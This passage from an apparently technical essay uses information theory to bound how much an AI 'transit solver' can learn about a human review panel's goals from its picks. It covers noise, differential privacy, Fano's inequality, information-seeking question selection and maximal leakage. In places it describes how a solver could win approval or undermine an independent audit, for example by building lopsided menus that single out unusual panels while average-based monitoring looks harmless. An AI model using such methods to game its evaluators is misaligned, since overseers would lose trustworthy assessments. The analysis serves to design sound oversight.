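H(C|G,M) ≈ (0.998 + 0.275)/2 ≈ 0.64 bits,

and the pick reveals the difference, about 0.19 bits. Most of what the solver can learn comes from the occasional pick of B. The panel is ten times as likely to pick B when the two layouts are nearly tied, so on seeing B, the solver raises the probability of the first goal from 50% to about 91%.

The noisy pick carried 0.19 bits, well below the 1-bit cap for two options. A perfect chooser could have revealed a full bit on a menu where the best option differed between the two goals. On this menu, the solver already knew which layout a perfect chooser would pick, so that pick revealed nothing. Noise raised both the uncertainty about the pick and the uncertainty that remains once the goal is known from zero, but it raised the first by more. This pick therefore carried more information with noise than without it, even though noise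 lowered the maximum a pick could carry.

The effect is largest at a moderate level of noise. In the same example, the pick carries about 0.26 bits at β = 2 and 0.15 bits at β = 10. It carries almost nothing at β = 100, where the panel picks A nearly every time under either goal, or near β = 0, where the panel picks each option about half the time.

Chan and colleagues also prove an extreme version, in which one action is worth some whole number of points, the other is worth 0, and the goal to be learned is that number. A rational person always takes the first action, which reveals nothing about the number, but a logit chooser takes it with a slightly different probability for each number. That probability therefore identifies the goal, however many possible goals there are. This doesn't contradict the cap either, because the proof concerns the exact probability, and a solver sees only picks.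 One pick between two actions still carries at most 1 bit, and estimating a probability precisely takes a great many picks.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that unlimited noiseless comparisons reveal only the order in which someone ranks the options, whereas unlimited noisy choices that follow the logit formula also reveal how much better one option is than another. They stress that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. Real people don't follow the logit formula exactly, so an AI system that relied on it would get the size of these differences at least somewhat wrong.

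If somebody could produce the noisy pick by scrambling the perfect chooser's pick, without knowing anything else about the goal, then the noisy pick can't carry more information about the goal than the perfect one. The panel that misses its favourite at a fixed rate meets this condition, but the logit panel doesn't, because its error rate depends on how close the layouts are in value, which the perfect pick doesn't reveal.

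### Adding noise on purpose

Scrambling the pick deliberately guarantees that the condition holds. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, is a standard way to do it. Say a clerk stands between the panel and the solver. The clerk learns the panel's real pick and reports it to the solver with probability

exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + k − 1),

and reports each of the other layouts with probability 1 / (exp(ε) + k − 1). The number ε sets the amount of noise, and smaller values mean more of it.

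This procedure satisfies local differential privacy, where "local" means that the noise is added before the data reach the learner. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines it for preference labels by requiring that, for any two true answers, the probability of any given report under one is at most exp(ε) times its probability under the other. If the solver already knows how the menu came about, no single report can change its odds between two goals by more than a factor of exp(ε), which is about 3 at ε = 1.1. In the logit example, by comparison, one pick of B changed the odds by a factor of 10. Because this limit applies to every report, it is stronger than a limit on the average. Maximal leakage is another way to measure this privacy risk.

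The clerk's formula is the logit formula for a favourite that leads a set of tied rivals, with ε in place of β times the lead. So at ε = 1.1, a report carries at most 0.19 bits for two layouts and 0.15 bits for eight. The limits are 0.72 and 1.45 bits at ε = 3, and 0.04 and 0.03 bits at ε = 0.5. Unlike the panel's own mistakes, the clerk's noise has a known rate that doesn't drop when the panel is well rested.

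A solver can't remove the noise from a report through better analysis. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) notes that anything computed from the scrambled labels, without using the originals, keeps the same privacy guarantee. It also finds that, for two-way comparisons, randomised response achieves the best worst-case accuracy of any locally private method.

How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on ε and on the number of labels. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained two language models to predict typical answers to 94 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion and gender equality. Randomised response gave more accurate predictions at most privacy levels than adding noise during training. Accuracy improved quickly as ε rose towards 10, then levelled off at the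 accuracy of ordinary training because there was almost no noise left. At ε = 9, the label for a question with four possible answers has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong, so Qi and colleagues expected fewer than one changed label among 1,500. By the capacity formula, each such label carries 1.99 of its 2 bits.

Other methods put the noise where it interferes less with learning. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) used rankings of eight responses at ε = 0.5, 1 and 3. Models learned more from the private labels when most of the changes fell on near-ties than when every comparison was equally likely to change. However, errors concentrated on near-ties can reveal which options were nearly tied. To limit leakage, the privacy guarantee has to cover the placement of the noise as well as the answers.

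*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that training on preferences under a strict privacy constraint performed comparably to training without one across several benchmarks and model families. This is possible because the method protects each label separately, and noise averages out over many labels.

That result should encourage the makers of the transit solver less than it does privacy researchers, who want a model to learn what people in general prefer without learning what any one person said. A model that performs normally after private training has still learned those general preferences, and a solver could use that knowledge to win approval. The loss of accuracy that troubles privacy researchers hardly matters here, though. The clerk can send the panel's real pick to the construction firm and the scrambled one to the solver, so the city still gets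 the layout that the panel chose.

Protecting each pick separately also gives people less privacy when they choose repeatedly. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) examines how to protect everything one person contributes, rather than each label alone. In its analysis, this makes the estimation error under randomised response grow with the square root of the number of labels per person. If the clerk instead keeps ε at 1.1 for every pick, the guarantee for the panel's whole record weakens with each city. One report can change the solver's odds between two goals by a factor of about 3, but ten reports can change them by a factor of up to 3^10, or 59,049.

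## What many picks reveal when the solver writes the menus

If the transit panel picks one of eight layouts for each of ten cities, its picks carry at most 30 bits on average, ten times the cap for one pick. The solver can get closer to this limit by studying every pick and designing the next menu to learn as much as it can, but it can't exceed 30 bits.

### Adding up the picks

Let T be the full transcript of n menus and n picks. The chain rule for mutual information splits what T reveals into what each new entry adds to the entries before it:

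I(G;T) = Σ [ I(G;M_t | past) + I(G;C_t | M_t, past) ],

where the sum runs over the n rounds and "past" means the transcript before round t. The first term, for the menu, is zero if the solver writes the menu from its own records, with or without random numbers that have nothing to do with the panel. The second term, for the pick, is at most log2 k in every round, so

I(G;T) ≤ n log2 k.

If the menus differ in size, their caps add up in the same way. A menu of eight followed by a menu of two gives at most 3 + 1 = 4 bits.

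Each term counts only new information. If a panel that never errs sees the same eight layouts twice, its second pick adds nothing, because the solver could already predict it.

A tree shows why it makes no difference whether the menus depend on earlier picks. Here the solver offers two layouts, A and B, for each of three cities, and writes a different menu after every possible history:

```
menu 1 ─┬─ A ─ menu 2 ─┬─ A ─ menu 4 ─┬─ A   transcript 1
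        │              │              └─ B   transcript 2
        │              └─ B ─ menu 5 ─┬─ A   transcript 3
        │                             └─ B   transcript 4
        └─ B ─ menu 3 ─┬─ A ─ menu 6 ─┬─ A   transcript 5
                       │              └─ B   transcript 6
                       └─ B ─ menu 7 ─┬─ A   transcript 7
                                      └─ B   transcript 8
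```

The panel's three picks trace one path through the tree from left to right, and the end of the path determines the whole transcript. There are 2^3 = 8 possible transcripts, so the solver learns at most 3 bits. With k layouts on each menu and n picks, there are k^n possible transcripts, and the solver learns at most log2 k^n = n log2 k bits. Rewriting menu 5 changes what transcripts 3 and 4 mean but doesn't create a ninth transcript. If the solver also tosses coins to write its menus, each set of tosses gives a tree of this kind, and the limit holds for every tree.

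### How many picks it takes to learn ten preferences

The panel's ten yes-or-no preferences give 1,024 equally likely profiles, or 10 bits of uncertainty. The smallest number of picks that could reveal the whole profile is 10 divided by the maximum number of bits one pick can carry, rounded up. For a panel that sometimes fails to pick its favourite, that maximum is the channel capacity.

| Layouts per menu | No errors | 5% errors | 25% errors |
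| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 picks | 15 | 53 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

With four layouts per menu and no errors, the solver can reach the minimum of five picks by settling two preferences with each menu. For example, the first menu could pair short walks or fast trains with elevated or underground track, in all four combinations, and keep everything else the same. The panel's pick then leaves 256 profiles, and the next four picks leave 64, 16, 4 and 1.

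Noise affects yes-or-no answers the most. When 25% of answers are wrong, each one carries at most 0.189 bits, so the minimum number needed rises from 10 to 53.

The columns with errors assume that mistakes are independent and that the error rate stays the same. If the panel's mistakes share a cause, such as tiredness, the solver can detect the cause from some picks and use it to interpret others. The total can then exceed n times the capacity, but it still can't exceed n log2 k.

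These figures are also minimums. A panel that errs at random could produce any sequence of picks under any profile, so the solver always has some chance of being wrong about the profile, even after 53 answers.

### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns a shortage of bits into a minimum error rate. Let P be the probability that the solver's best guess at the whole profile is wrong, and let N be the number of possible profiles. Then

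H(P) + P log2(N − 1) ≥ H(G|T),

where H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong.

This holds because someone who knows the true profile could correct the solver's guess in two steps. They first say whether the guess is wrong, which takes H(P) bits on average. If it is wrong, they say which of the other N − 1 profiles is right, which takes at most log2(N − 1) more bits. The solver then knows the profile, so the correction must supply at least as much information as the solver was missing. *Quantum information theory* makes the same argument formally by adding a variable that records whether the guess was wrong. The left-hand side has the same form as the noise term for a panel that misses its favourite, with the solver's guess in place of the panel's pick.

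For equally likely profiles, Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a simpler version, which in bits reads

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log2 N,

where I is the information that the guess carries about the profile. The guess can't carry more than the transcript it comes from. After ten yes-or-no answers with 25% errors, the solver has at most 1.89 bits, so it gets the profile wrong at least 71% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, by the fuller inequality, it needs at least 8.53 bits. That takes at least 46 such answers, or 11 picks from menus of four.

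No method of analysis can get below these error rates, so statisticians use Fano's inequality to prove that a task is impossible with too little data. Scarlett and Cevher apply it to questions fixed in advance and to questions that depend on earlier answers.

A simple strategy may need far more picks than the minimum. For example, the solver could ask about each preference separately, 19 times each, and go with the majority answer. If each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, the solver gets all ten preferences right about 91% of the time. But this takes 190 answers, roughly four times the minimum for 90% accuracy on all ten.

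A solver that only needs to learn whether the panel likes tidy maps can stop much sooner, because the majority of five answers is right about 90% of the time. Fano's inequality for the whole profile doesn't rule this out, since the solver can know this one preference well and still have almost no chance of guessing the other nine.

### How a solver gets close to the cap

A solver that wants to learn quickly can score each possible menu before showing it. The usual score is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 as a measure of how much an experiment teaches. For a menu M, given the transcript so far, it is

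EIG(M) = H(C|M) − H(C|G,M).

This is the mutual information from the derivation of the cap, which the solver now uses to choose a menu. It is highest when the menu divides the remaining goals evenly and a person with any one of those goals would respond clearly.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a system that chooses a language model's questions this way. They tested it on Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden person, animal or thing from up to twenty yes-or-no answers. Before each question, the system

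1. asks the model for a varied list of possible targets, and drops any that don't fit the earlier answers;
2. asks the model for candidate questions, usually 15;
3. has the model estimate the probability of each answer for every target still on the list;
4. computes each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

In step 4, the system weights every remaining target equally. It computes the entropy of the average answer, then subtracts the average entropy of the answers for individual targets. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a game in which the questioner already knows the target is a man born in the 20th century. The remaining candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley.

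| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the target were known | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 bits |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

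The questioner can already predict the first two answers. It couldn't predict the answer about metal even if it knew that the target was Elvis, so that answer would hardly help to identify him. The question about Europe divides the candidates almost evenly and has a clear answer for most of them, so it yields 0.80 bits out of a possible 1.

A menu can help a solver learn the panel's goals without giving the panel the best options. A transit solver that maximised expected information gain would sometimes include a layout it didn't expect to work well, because the panel's reaction would reveal something about its goals.

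### Twenty Questions and film tastes

Choudhury and colleagues played the game with 100 hidden targets in each of three sets. They compared their system with a plain request to ask a good question and with an earlier approach that picks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found the target this often:

| Targets | Plain request | Even split | Expected information gain |
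| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% |

Even splitting assumes that each target gives one definite answer to every question, so it ignores the second term of the formula and can waste turns on questions like the one about metal. The gain over even splitting is modest for animals but more than 20 percentage points for the other two sets.

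Much of the improvement over a plain request comes from removing targets that contradict earlier answers. When Choudhury and colleagues skipped this step, GPT-4o's success on animals fell from 93% to 25%. In one game, a smaller version of GPT-4o learned that the target was male and then suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. GPT-4o also did worse, at 70%, when it judged for itself which of the same candidate questions was most informative.

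The cap on questions didn't limit the plain request's results. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^20 possibilities, a little over a million. Telling 100 animals apart takes only 6.6 bits, although the questioner didn't have the list and had to consider other animals too.

The second experiment is closer to the transit panel's situation because it concerned tastes, and questions about taste rarely have clear-cut answers. Choudhury and colleagues took the film ratings of 200 real users and had a language model write a paragraph describing each user's taste. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with five options, the last always "none of the above". The answers could therefore carry at most 5 × log2 5 ≈ 11.6 bits. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films.

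Choosing questions by expected information gain led to better-rated recommendations than a plain request did, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions. Choosing the questions with the least predictable answers did not improve on a plain request, because an unpredictable answer can be irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, someone's favourite ice cream is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their taste in films.

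In both experiments, a language model answered the questions instead of a person. The model had the hidden target or the taste profile, and it also rated the recommended films. The method kept its advantage when the questioner and the answerer were different models, so the advantage doesn't depend on the questioner predicting a copy of itself. But a questioner that underestimates how inconsistent real people are will expect to learn more from their answers than it does.

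Two later papers support the measure in other settings. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a human annotator judged which question in each of 200 pairs would better narrow down the remaining possibilities. The annotator agreed with a normalised version of expected information gain in 153 pairs (76.5%). This is evidence of how well the measure ranks questions, not of how people answer them. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applied the measure to a shopping assistant. The assistant was more likely to find the customer's preferred product than versions that relied on prompting alone.

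### Building the skill into the model

Scoring every candidate question is slow. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask informative questions without this calculation. During training on Twenty Questions, a model received a reward for each question's expected information gain, a larger reward for naming the target, and a small penalty for every turn that didn't end the game.

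Training more than doubled the success rate of a model with seven billion parameters on kinds of target it hadn't trained on. The trained model also ran at least 25 times faster than Hartmann and colleagues' own version of BED-LLM. A model with 14 billion parameters improved much less, by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. There is little evidence so far that the skill carries over to other tasks. In a test where the models question a simulated patient, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's barely changed.

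Newer models may not need BED-LLM's bookkeeping either. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' beliefs with the exact answers from Bayes' rule as evidence accumulated. Models that had to answer immediately did badly, but those that could reason first came much closer, and the best of them stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers in Twenty Questions. In an invented protein-classification task with a known solution, the same model identified the right protein as well as an ideal reasoner. When the mathematics had no exact solution, a model that could run code wrote a simulation and came close to the right answer.

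Given these results, the makers of the transit solver can't count on sloppy record-keeping to hold its learning well below the cap. They also can't rule out information-seeking just because the solver has no component that computes expected information gain, since training can teach the model itself to seek information.

### Choosing comparisons in advance

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences often send comparisons to human raters in large batches, so they have to choose all their menus before anyone answers. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many outputs for each prompt and asking people to compare only the most useful pairs, because extra outputs are cheap to generate and human judgments are expensive.

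Their theory covers direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. With n comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by an amount roughly proportional to

tr(I Σ⁺) / n.

Here I is a matrix (not the mutual information) that measures how much an error in each direction of the model's parameters would change its behaviour. Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction, Σ⁺ is its inverse over the directions that comparisons can reveal, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. A good set of pairs makes this quantity small by concentrating on directions that affect behaviour. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower limits of this form, so no method of analysing the same comparisons can do much better.

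The ideal set of pairs depends on the preferences that the comparisons are meant to uncover, so Han and colleagues use the model's parameters before preference training as a stand-in. In simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing the true preferences, while comparing the outputs that the model was most likely to produce worked poorly. They also trained small language models on film reviews and on conversations with an assistant. With the same number of comparisons, pairs chosen by their method gave better results than arbitrarily chosen pairs. Another language model judged the results for the assistant conversations.

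Their measure is based on the quality of the trained model, while expected information gain is based on uncertainty about the goal, so the two can favour different pairs. For example, a comparison may reveal a lot about someone's taste without affecting what the model later does.

### Adaptive and fixed menus

Writing each menu after seeing the previous pick can save a lot of time. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) gives an example in which an attacker who extracts secrets by asking questions is looking for a secret bit in one of many numbered envelopes. Each of the other envelopes contains a note with the number of the right one. An attacker who can read the first note before choosing again needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who has to list the envelopes in advance may have to open nearly all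 of them.

Boreale and Pampaloni also show that the advantage of adapting is limited. Suppose an adaptive plan lasts n rounds and uses r different questions across all its branches. A fixed list that contains each of those questions n times, r × n in total, reveals at least as much. If the answers contain no noise, asking each question once is enough.

This limit is loose for a solver that writes new menus. An adaptive plan with four layouts and five picks can use up to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 different menus, so the matching fixed list could contain 341 menus without noise, or 1,705 with noise. In favourable cases, far fewer fixed menus are enough. For example, the five menus that each settle two preferences work just as well when the solver writes them all in advance.

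BED-LLM adapts to earlier answers but doesn't plan ahead, because it chooses each question for its immediate gain. This can lead to worse choices, as a variant of the envelope example shows. In this variant, envelope 1 always contains the number of the envelope that holds the secret bit, and the remaining envelopes are empty. With 100 envelopes, opening envelope 1 reveals nothing about the bit itself, while opening any other reveals about 0.01 bits on average. A questioner that looks only one step ahead therefore skips envelope 1, although opening it first would guarantee finding the bit on the second try.

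Boreale and Pampaloni show how to find the best plan by working backwards from the last round. The value of a menu is its expected information gain now plus the average value of the best plan for the remaining rounds. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable. With 100 possible menus and eight possible responses to each, there are 800 branches after one round and over 500 million after three.

### Goals that no menu can separate

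Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, over an unlimited number of rounds, adaptive and fixed strategies can reveal the same maximum amount of information, which depends only on which secrets the available questions can tell apart. Two secrets are indistinguishable if every available question gets each possible answer with the same probability under both. The most that anyone can learn is which group of indistinguishable secrets contains the true one. With K groups, that is at most log2 K bits.

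In one of their examples, an attacker has a table of ten hospital records without names and wants to find a particular man's record. The attacker can ask for his postcode, age and discharge date. Two pairs of records match on all three, so the ten records form eight groups. If the attacker starts with no idea which record is his, asking all three questions gives 2.92 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify it. If his record is in the pair where one patient had heart disease and the other had flu, the attacker never learns which he had, because repeating the questions gives the same answers.

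The transit panel's total therefore has a second limit:

I(G;T) ≤ min(n log2 k, log2 K).

Suppose two of the panel's ten preferences concern ticket prices, which no layout shows, and these two preferences don't affect the panel's picks. The 1,024 profiles then form 256 groups, so the solver can learn at most 8 bits from the picks, even after a thousand cities.

The groups depend on the menus and on how the panel chooses. A menu that showed ticket prices would split the groups further. Noise can also split them, since a logit chooser's mistakes reveal how close two layouts are in value. Boreale and Pampaloni's result assumes that the secret stays fixed and that each answer depends only on the secret and the question, so it doesn't cover a panel whose tastes change over ten cities.

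*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a case where the missing information concerns what people want. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction where bidding honestly is the best strategy. The auctioneer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark chocolate "sour", and the person bids more for the milk chocolate. They also bid more when the auctioneer has just mentioned a high number, and less after a low one.

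A number the person has just heard might affect their bids because they have a bias called anchoring, or because they enjoy naming prices close to it. The higher bids on milk chocolate may be because they prefer it, because they prefer dark chocolate but are biased towards anything with a pleasant description, or because they prefer dark chocolate but enjoy the pleasant description. Combining the two explanations for the number's effect with the three for the higher bids gives six pairs of biases and preferences, all of which produce the same bids.

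If an observer considers the six pairs equally likely, identifying the true one takes log2 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information, and the bids in this auction provide none of it, however many there are. An observer who concludes that the person prefers milk chocolate may be wrong, and more bids would never reveal the error.

In a different experiment, the person could choose which number the auctioneer mentions. Armstrong argues that their choice can distinguish a taste for matching numbers from an anchoring bias only if the observer already assumes certain things about people, such as that they want to keep their money and can recognise their own biases. Under those assumptions, someone who enjoys matching numbers would choose a low one, so that they could match it and pay less, while someone who knows about their anchoring bias might choose the price they already had in mind, to cancel the bias.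 Without those assumptions, the observer can explain the new behaviour by adding another preference, for naming one's true price when asked. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because Armstrong argues that treating people as fully rational will always be simpler than describing their real mixture of preferences and biases.

The argument applies more strongly to the transit solver, whose makers deliberately left these assumptions out, than to a system trained on human writing, which has already picked up many of them. Leaving them out may keep the solver from ever learning what the panel really wants, but it doesn't protect the audit, because the solver could predict every bid even if it could never tell the six kinds of bidder apart.

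## Average bits and the chance of a correct guess

The limits of log2 k bits for one pick and n log2 k bits for n picks apply to averages, and a single pick can reveal much more. Two sets of picks can also carry about the same number of bits on average but give a solver very different chances of guessing a secret.

### Rare picks

Suppose the solver offers two layouts and expects the panel to take layout B once in 1,000 times. The entropy of the pick is

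0.001 log2 1,000 + 0.999 log2(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0100 + 0.0014 = 0.0114 bits,

so the pick carries at most 0.011 bits on average. But if the panel never errs and does take B, the solver can discard every goal that would have led to A. Those goals held 99.9% of the probability, so each remaining goal becomes 1,000 times as likely as before. That is a gain of log2 1,000, or about 10 bits.

*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a single observation reveals. The pointwise maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation raises the probability of any goal. When the goal fully determines the pick, a pick that had probability p leaks log2(1/p) bits, so rarer picks leak more.

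A solver could build such a menu on purpose. For the panel with ten yes-or-no preferences and 1,024 equally likely profiles, it could offer two layouts. Layout A is tolerable to everyone. Layout B is ideal for one profile but has a serious flaw for anyone who differs from it on even one preference. Only one panel in 1,024 would choose B, and that choice would reveal all ten preferences. If the solver showed this menu to 10,000 panels, it should expect to learn the full profiles of about ten.

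A solver that maximised expected information gain would never choose this menu, because an evenly balanced pair of layouts yields a full bit. The menu is useful only to a solver that benefits from finding an unusual chooser, such as a panel that never checks the travel times. Engineers who monitored only the average would see 0.011 bits per pick and have no reason to worry.

Choice noise makes the trick harder. If panels choose the wrong layout 5% of the time, most picks of B are mistakes, and a pick of B raises the probability of the special profile only from 0.1% to 1.8%. The solver can reduce these mistakes by making B so bad for panels without the special profile that they rarely pick it.

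### Smith's example

Average bits can also mislead about the chance of guessing a secret. Issa and colleagues show this with an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. In one version of it, the secret is a string of 80 random bits, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 2^−80. An observer sees the output of one of two channels:

- The all-or-nothing channel reveals the whole secret if the secret, read as a number, is divisible by 8. Otherwise it sends a fixed signal.
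- The prefix channel always reveals the first 11 bits of the secret and nothing else.

| | All-or-nothing | Prefix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average information | 10.17 bits | 11 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole secret | at least 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^69, or about 1 in 6 × 10^20 |

The prefix channel leaks slightly more than the all-or-nothing channel, as measured by mutual information. But an observer of the all-or-nothing channel learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the prefix channel will almost certainly never guess it. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference because it is an average, and 80 bits one time in eight averages to the same figure as 10 bits every time.

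Fano's inequality doesn't help here. With 10.17 bits out of 80, it limits the success rate only to about 14%, and the all-or-nothing channel reaches 12.5%. So a guarantee based only on average bits has to allow for something like the all-or-nothing channel.

A short menu can't behave that way, however. The all-or-nothing channel needs a separate signal for every multiple of 8, or 2^77 signals plus the fixed one, while a pick from eight layouts has only eight possible signals.

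### Maximal leakage

Maximal leakage turns this observation about the number of signals into a guarantee. Let U be any secret connected to the pick only through the panel's goal, such as the panel's full profile, a single preference, or the district where its chair lives. Seeing the pick multiplies the solver's chance of guessing U correctly by some factor. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such factor over all possible secrets U.

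This looks impossible to compute, since there are infinitely many secrets to check. But Issa and colleagues prove that it has a simple formula:

L(G→C) = log2 Σ_c max_g P(c|g).

One measure of leakage adds up the largest probability that each possible pick has under any goal, then takes the logarithm of the sum. In Smith's example, the all-or-nothing channel leaks about 77 bits by this measure and the prefix channel leaks 11.

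The proof that no secret can exceed the formula is short. Fix the menu and the earlier transcript. After seeing pick c, the solver does best to guess the value u with the largest joint probability P(u,c), so its overall chance of being right is

Σ_c max_u P(u,c).

Since the pick depends on U only through the goal,

P(u,c) = Σ_g P(u,g) P(c|g) ≤ P(u) max_g P(c|g).

Adding up over the picks gives

chance after the pick ≤ max_u P(u) × Σ_c max_g P(c|g).

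The term max_u P(u) is the solver's chance of guessing U before the pick, so the ratio can't exceed the sum. The sum has k terms, each at most 1, so it is at most k, and maximal leakage is at most log2 k.

To show that some secret reaches the value the formula gives, Issa and colleagues split the likelier goals into pieces until all the pieces are about equally likely. For example, suppose the solver is 90% sure that the panel prefers layout A to layout B, and the panel picks wrongly 25% of the time. If the panel picks B, the chance that it prefers A falls only to 75%. The solver's best guess is A whichever layout the panel picks, so the pick doesn't help it guess the favourite.

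Suppose the panel's chair comes from one of ten equally likely districts, and panels chaired from nine of them prefer A. Before the pick, the solver has a 10% chance of guessing the district correctly. After the pick, it guesses one of the nine districts if the panel picked A and the tenth if the panel picked B, and it is right 15% of the time. The chance rises by a factor of 1.5, which matches the formula: 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, or 0.58 bits.

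Engineers can therefore use maximal leakage without knowing which secret a solver might try to guess. They also don't need to know the probability the solver assigns to each goal, because the formula depends only on which goals it assigns a nonzero probability.

By this measure, the menu that singles out one profile in 1,024 leaks a full bit, the same as a balanced menu of two options. Each doubles the average chance of guessing the whole profile, from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. The solver always has a 1 in 512 chance after the balanced menu, whereas the lopsided menu identifies the profile with certainty once in 1,024 times and reveals almost nothing the rest of the time.

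### What n picks can do to a guess

With n picks from menus of k, there are k^n possible transcripts, so the same proof shows that

chance of guessing any secret afterwards ≤ k^n × chance beforehand.

This holds even if the solver writes each menu after seeing the earlier picks. Issa and colleagues prove a chain rule under which the leakage of the whole transcript is at most the leakage of the earlier picks plus that of the next pick, calculated for the history that makes the next pick's leakage largest. Each pick therefore adds at most log2 k bits.

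Four picks from menus of eight carry at most 12 bits. If the solver had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing some secret beforehand, its chance afterwards is at most 8^4 = 4,096 in a million, or about one in 244. An average of 12 bits wouldn't guarantee this limit. For a secret with a million equally likely values, a channel that reveals the secret 60% of the time and nothing otherwise also carries about 12 bits on average, but an observer can guess correctly 60% of the time.

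The factor stays the same if the solver gets several guesses. With ten guesses, the chance that one of them is right goes from ten in a million to at most 4.1%. Issa and colleagues prove that the same factor also holds, on average over the picks, for a solver that decides which secret to guess only after seeing the pick. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) extends this result to any non-negative reward that depends on the probability the solver gives to the right answer.

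The guarantee is useful only for secrets that were already hard to guess. If the solver assigns a 50% chance that the panel prefers tidy maps, one pick between a tidy map and a sprawling one can raise that to 100%, which is within the limit because one bit can at most double (2^1) the chance of a correct guess. A limit of 12 bits protects a panel's password or complete profile, but not a simple fact about its taste, which may be all a solver needs to undermine an independent audit.

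A pick that multiplies the chance of a correct guess can reduce the work of finding the answer by a different factor. Suppose a secret has only one possible value if the panel prefers A, but a million equally likely values if it prefers B, and the two goals are equally likely. A solver who tries values one at a time needs about 250,000 guesses on average, but only one if a reliable pick shows that the panel prefers A. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2024) proves that this reduction has no limit when a pick rules out a goal that the solver had considered possible.

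### How often a pick can exceed the cap

Maximal leakage is also an average, though it averages the factor itself instead of the factor's logarithm. Saeidian and colleagues give two channels that leak exactly 1 bit by this measure but treat the unluckiest person very differently. In terms of the transit panel, there are three equally likely goals, X, Y and Z, and three layouts:

| Goal | Picks in the lopsided case | Picks in the even case |
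| --- | --- | --- |
| X | always layout 1 | layout 1 two thirds of the time, the others one sixth each |
| Y | layout 1 or 2, half the time each | layout 2 two thirds of the time, the others one sixth each |
| Z | layout 2 or 3, half the time each | layout 3 two thirds of the time, the others one sixth each |

In the lopsided case, only a panel with goal Z picks layout 3, so that pick reveals the goal completely. It happens one time in six. In the even case, a pick can raise a goal's probability from one third to two thirds at most.

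Although no single pick has to stay below log2 k bits, picks that go far above it must be rare. The factor by which a pick raises the probability of the goal it favours most is at most k on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches t times its average is at most 1/t. Therefore

chance that a pick leaks log2 k + b bits or more ≤ 2^−b.

With two layouts, the chance that a pick leaks 10 bits is at most 1 in 512. The menu that singles out one profile in 1,024 leaks that much 1 time in 1,024, which is half the limit. For a transcript with a cap of 12 bits, the chance of leaking 22 bits or more is at most 1 in 1,024. These probabilities depend on the solver's own beliefs, so if the profile it considers rare is actually common, revealing picks will be common too.

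The clerk who stands between the panel and the solver can't prevent this simply by withholding any pick that reveals too much. If the clerk is silent exactly when the panel picks B, the solver learns as much from the silence as it would from B. Saeidian and colleagues concede that discarding the most revealing outcomes can itself leak the secret. The clerk would have to report A when the panel picks B, so that the solver couldn't tell the two picks apart.

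### Two measures of a noisy pick

Mutual information and maximal leakage are equal for a reliable pick from a balanced menu, but they differ when the pick is noisy. A yes-or-no answer with a 25% error rate carries at most 0.19 bits on average, but its maximal leakage is log2(2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.58 bits, because it raises the chance of guessing the right answer from 50% to 75%.

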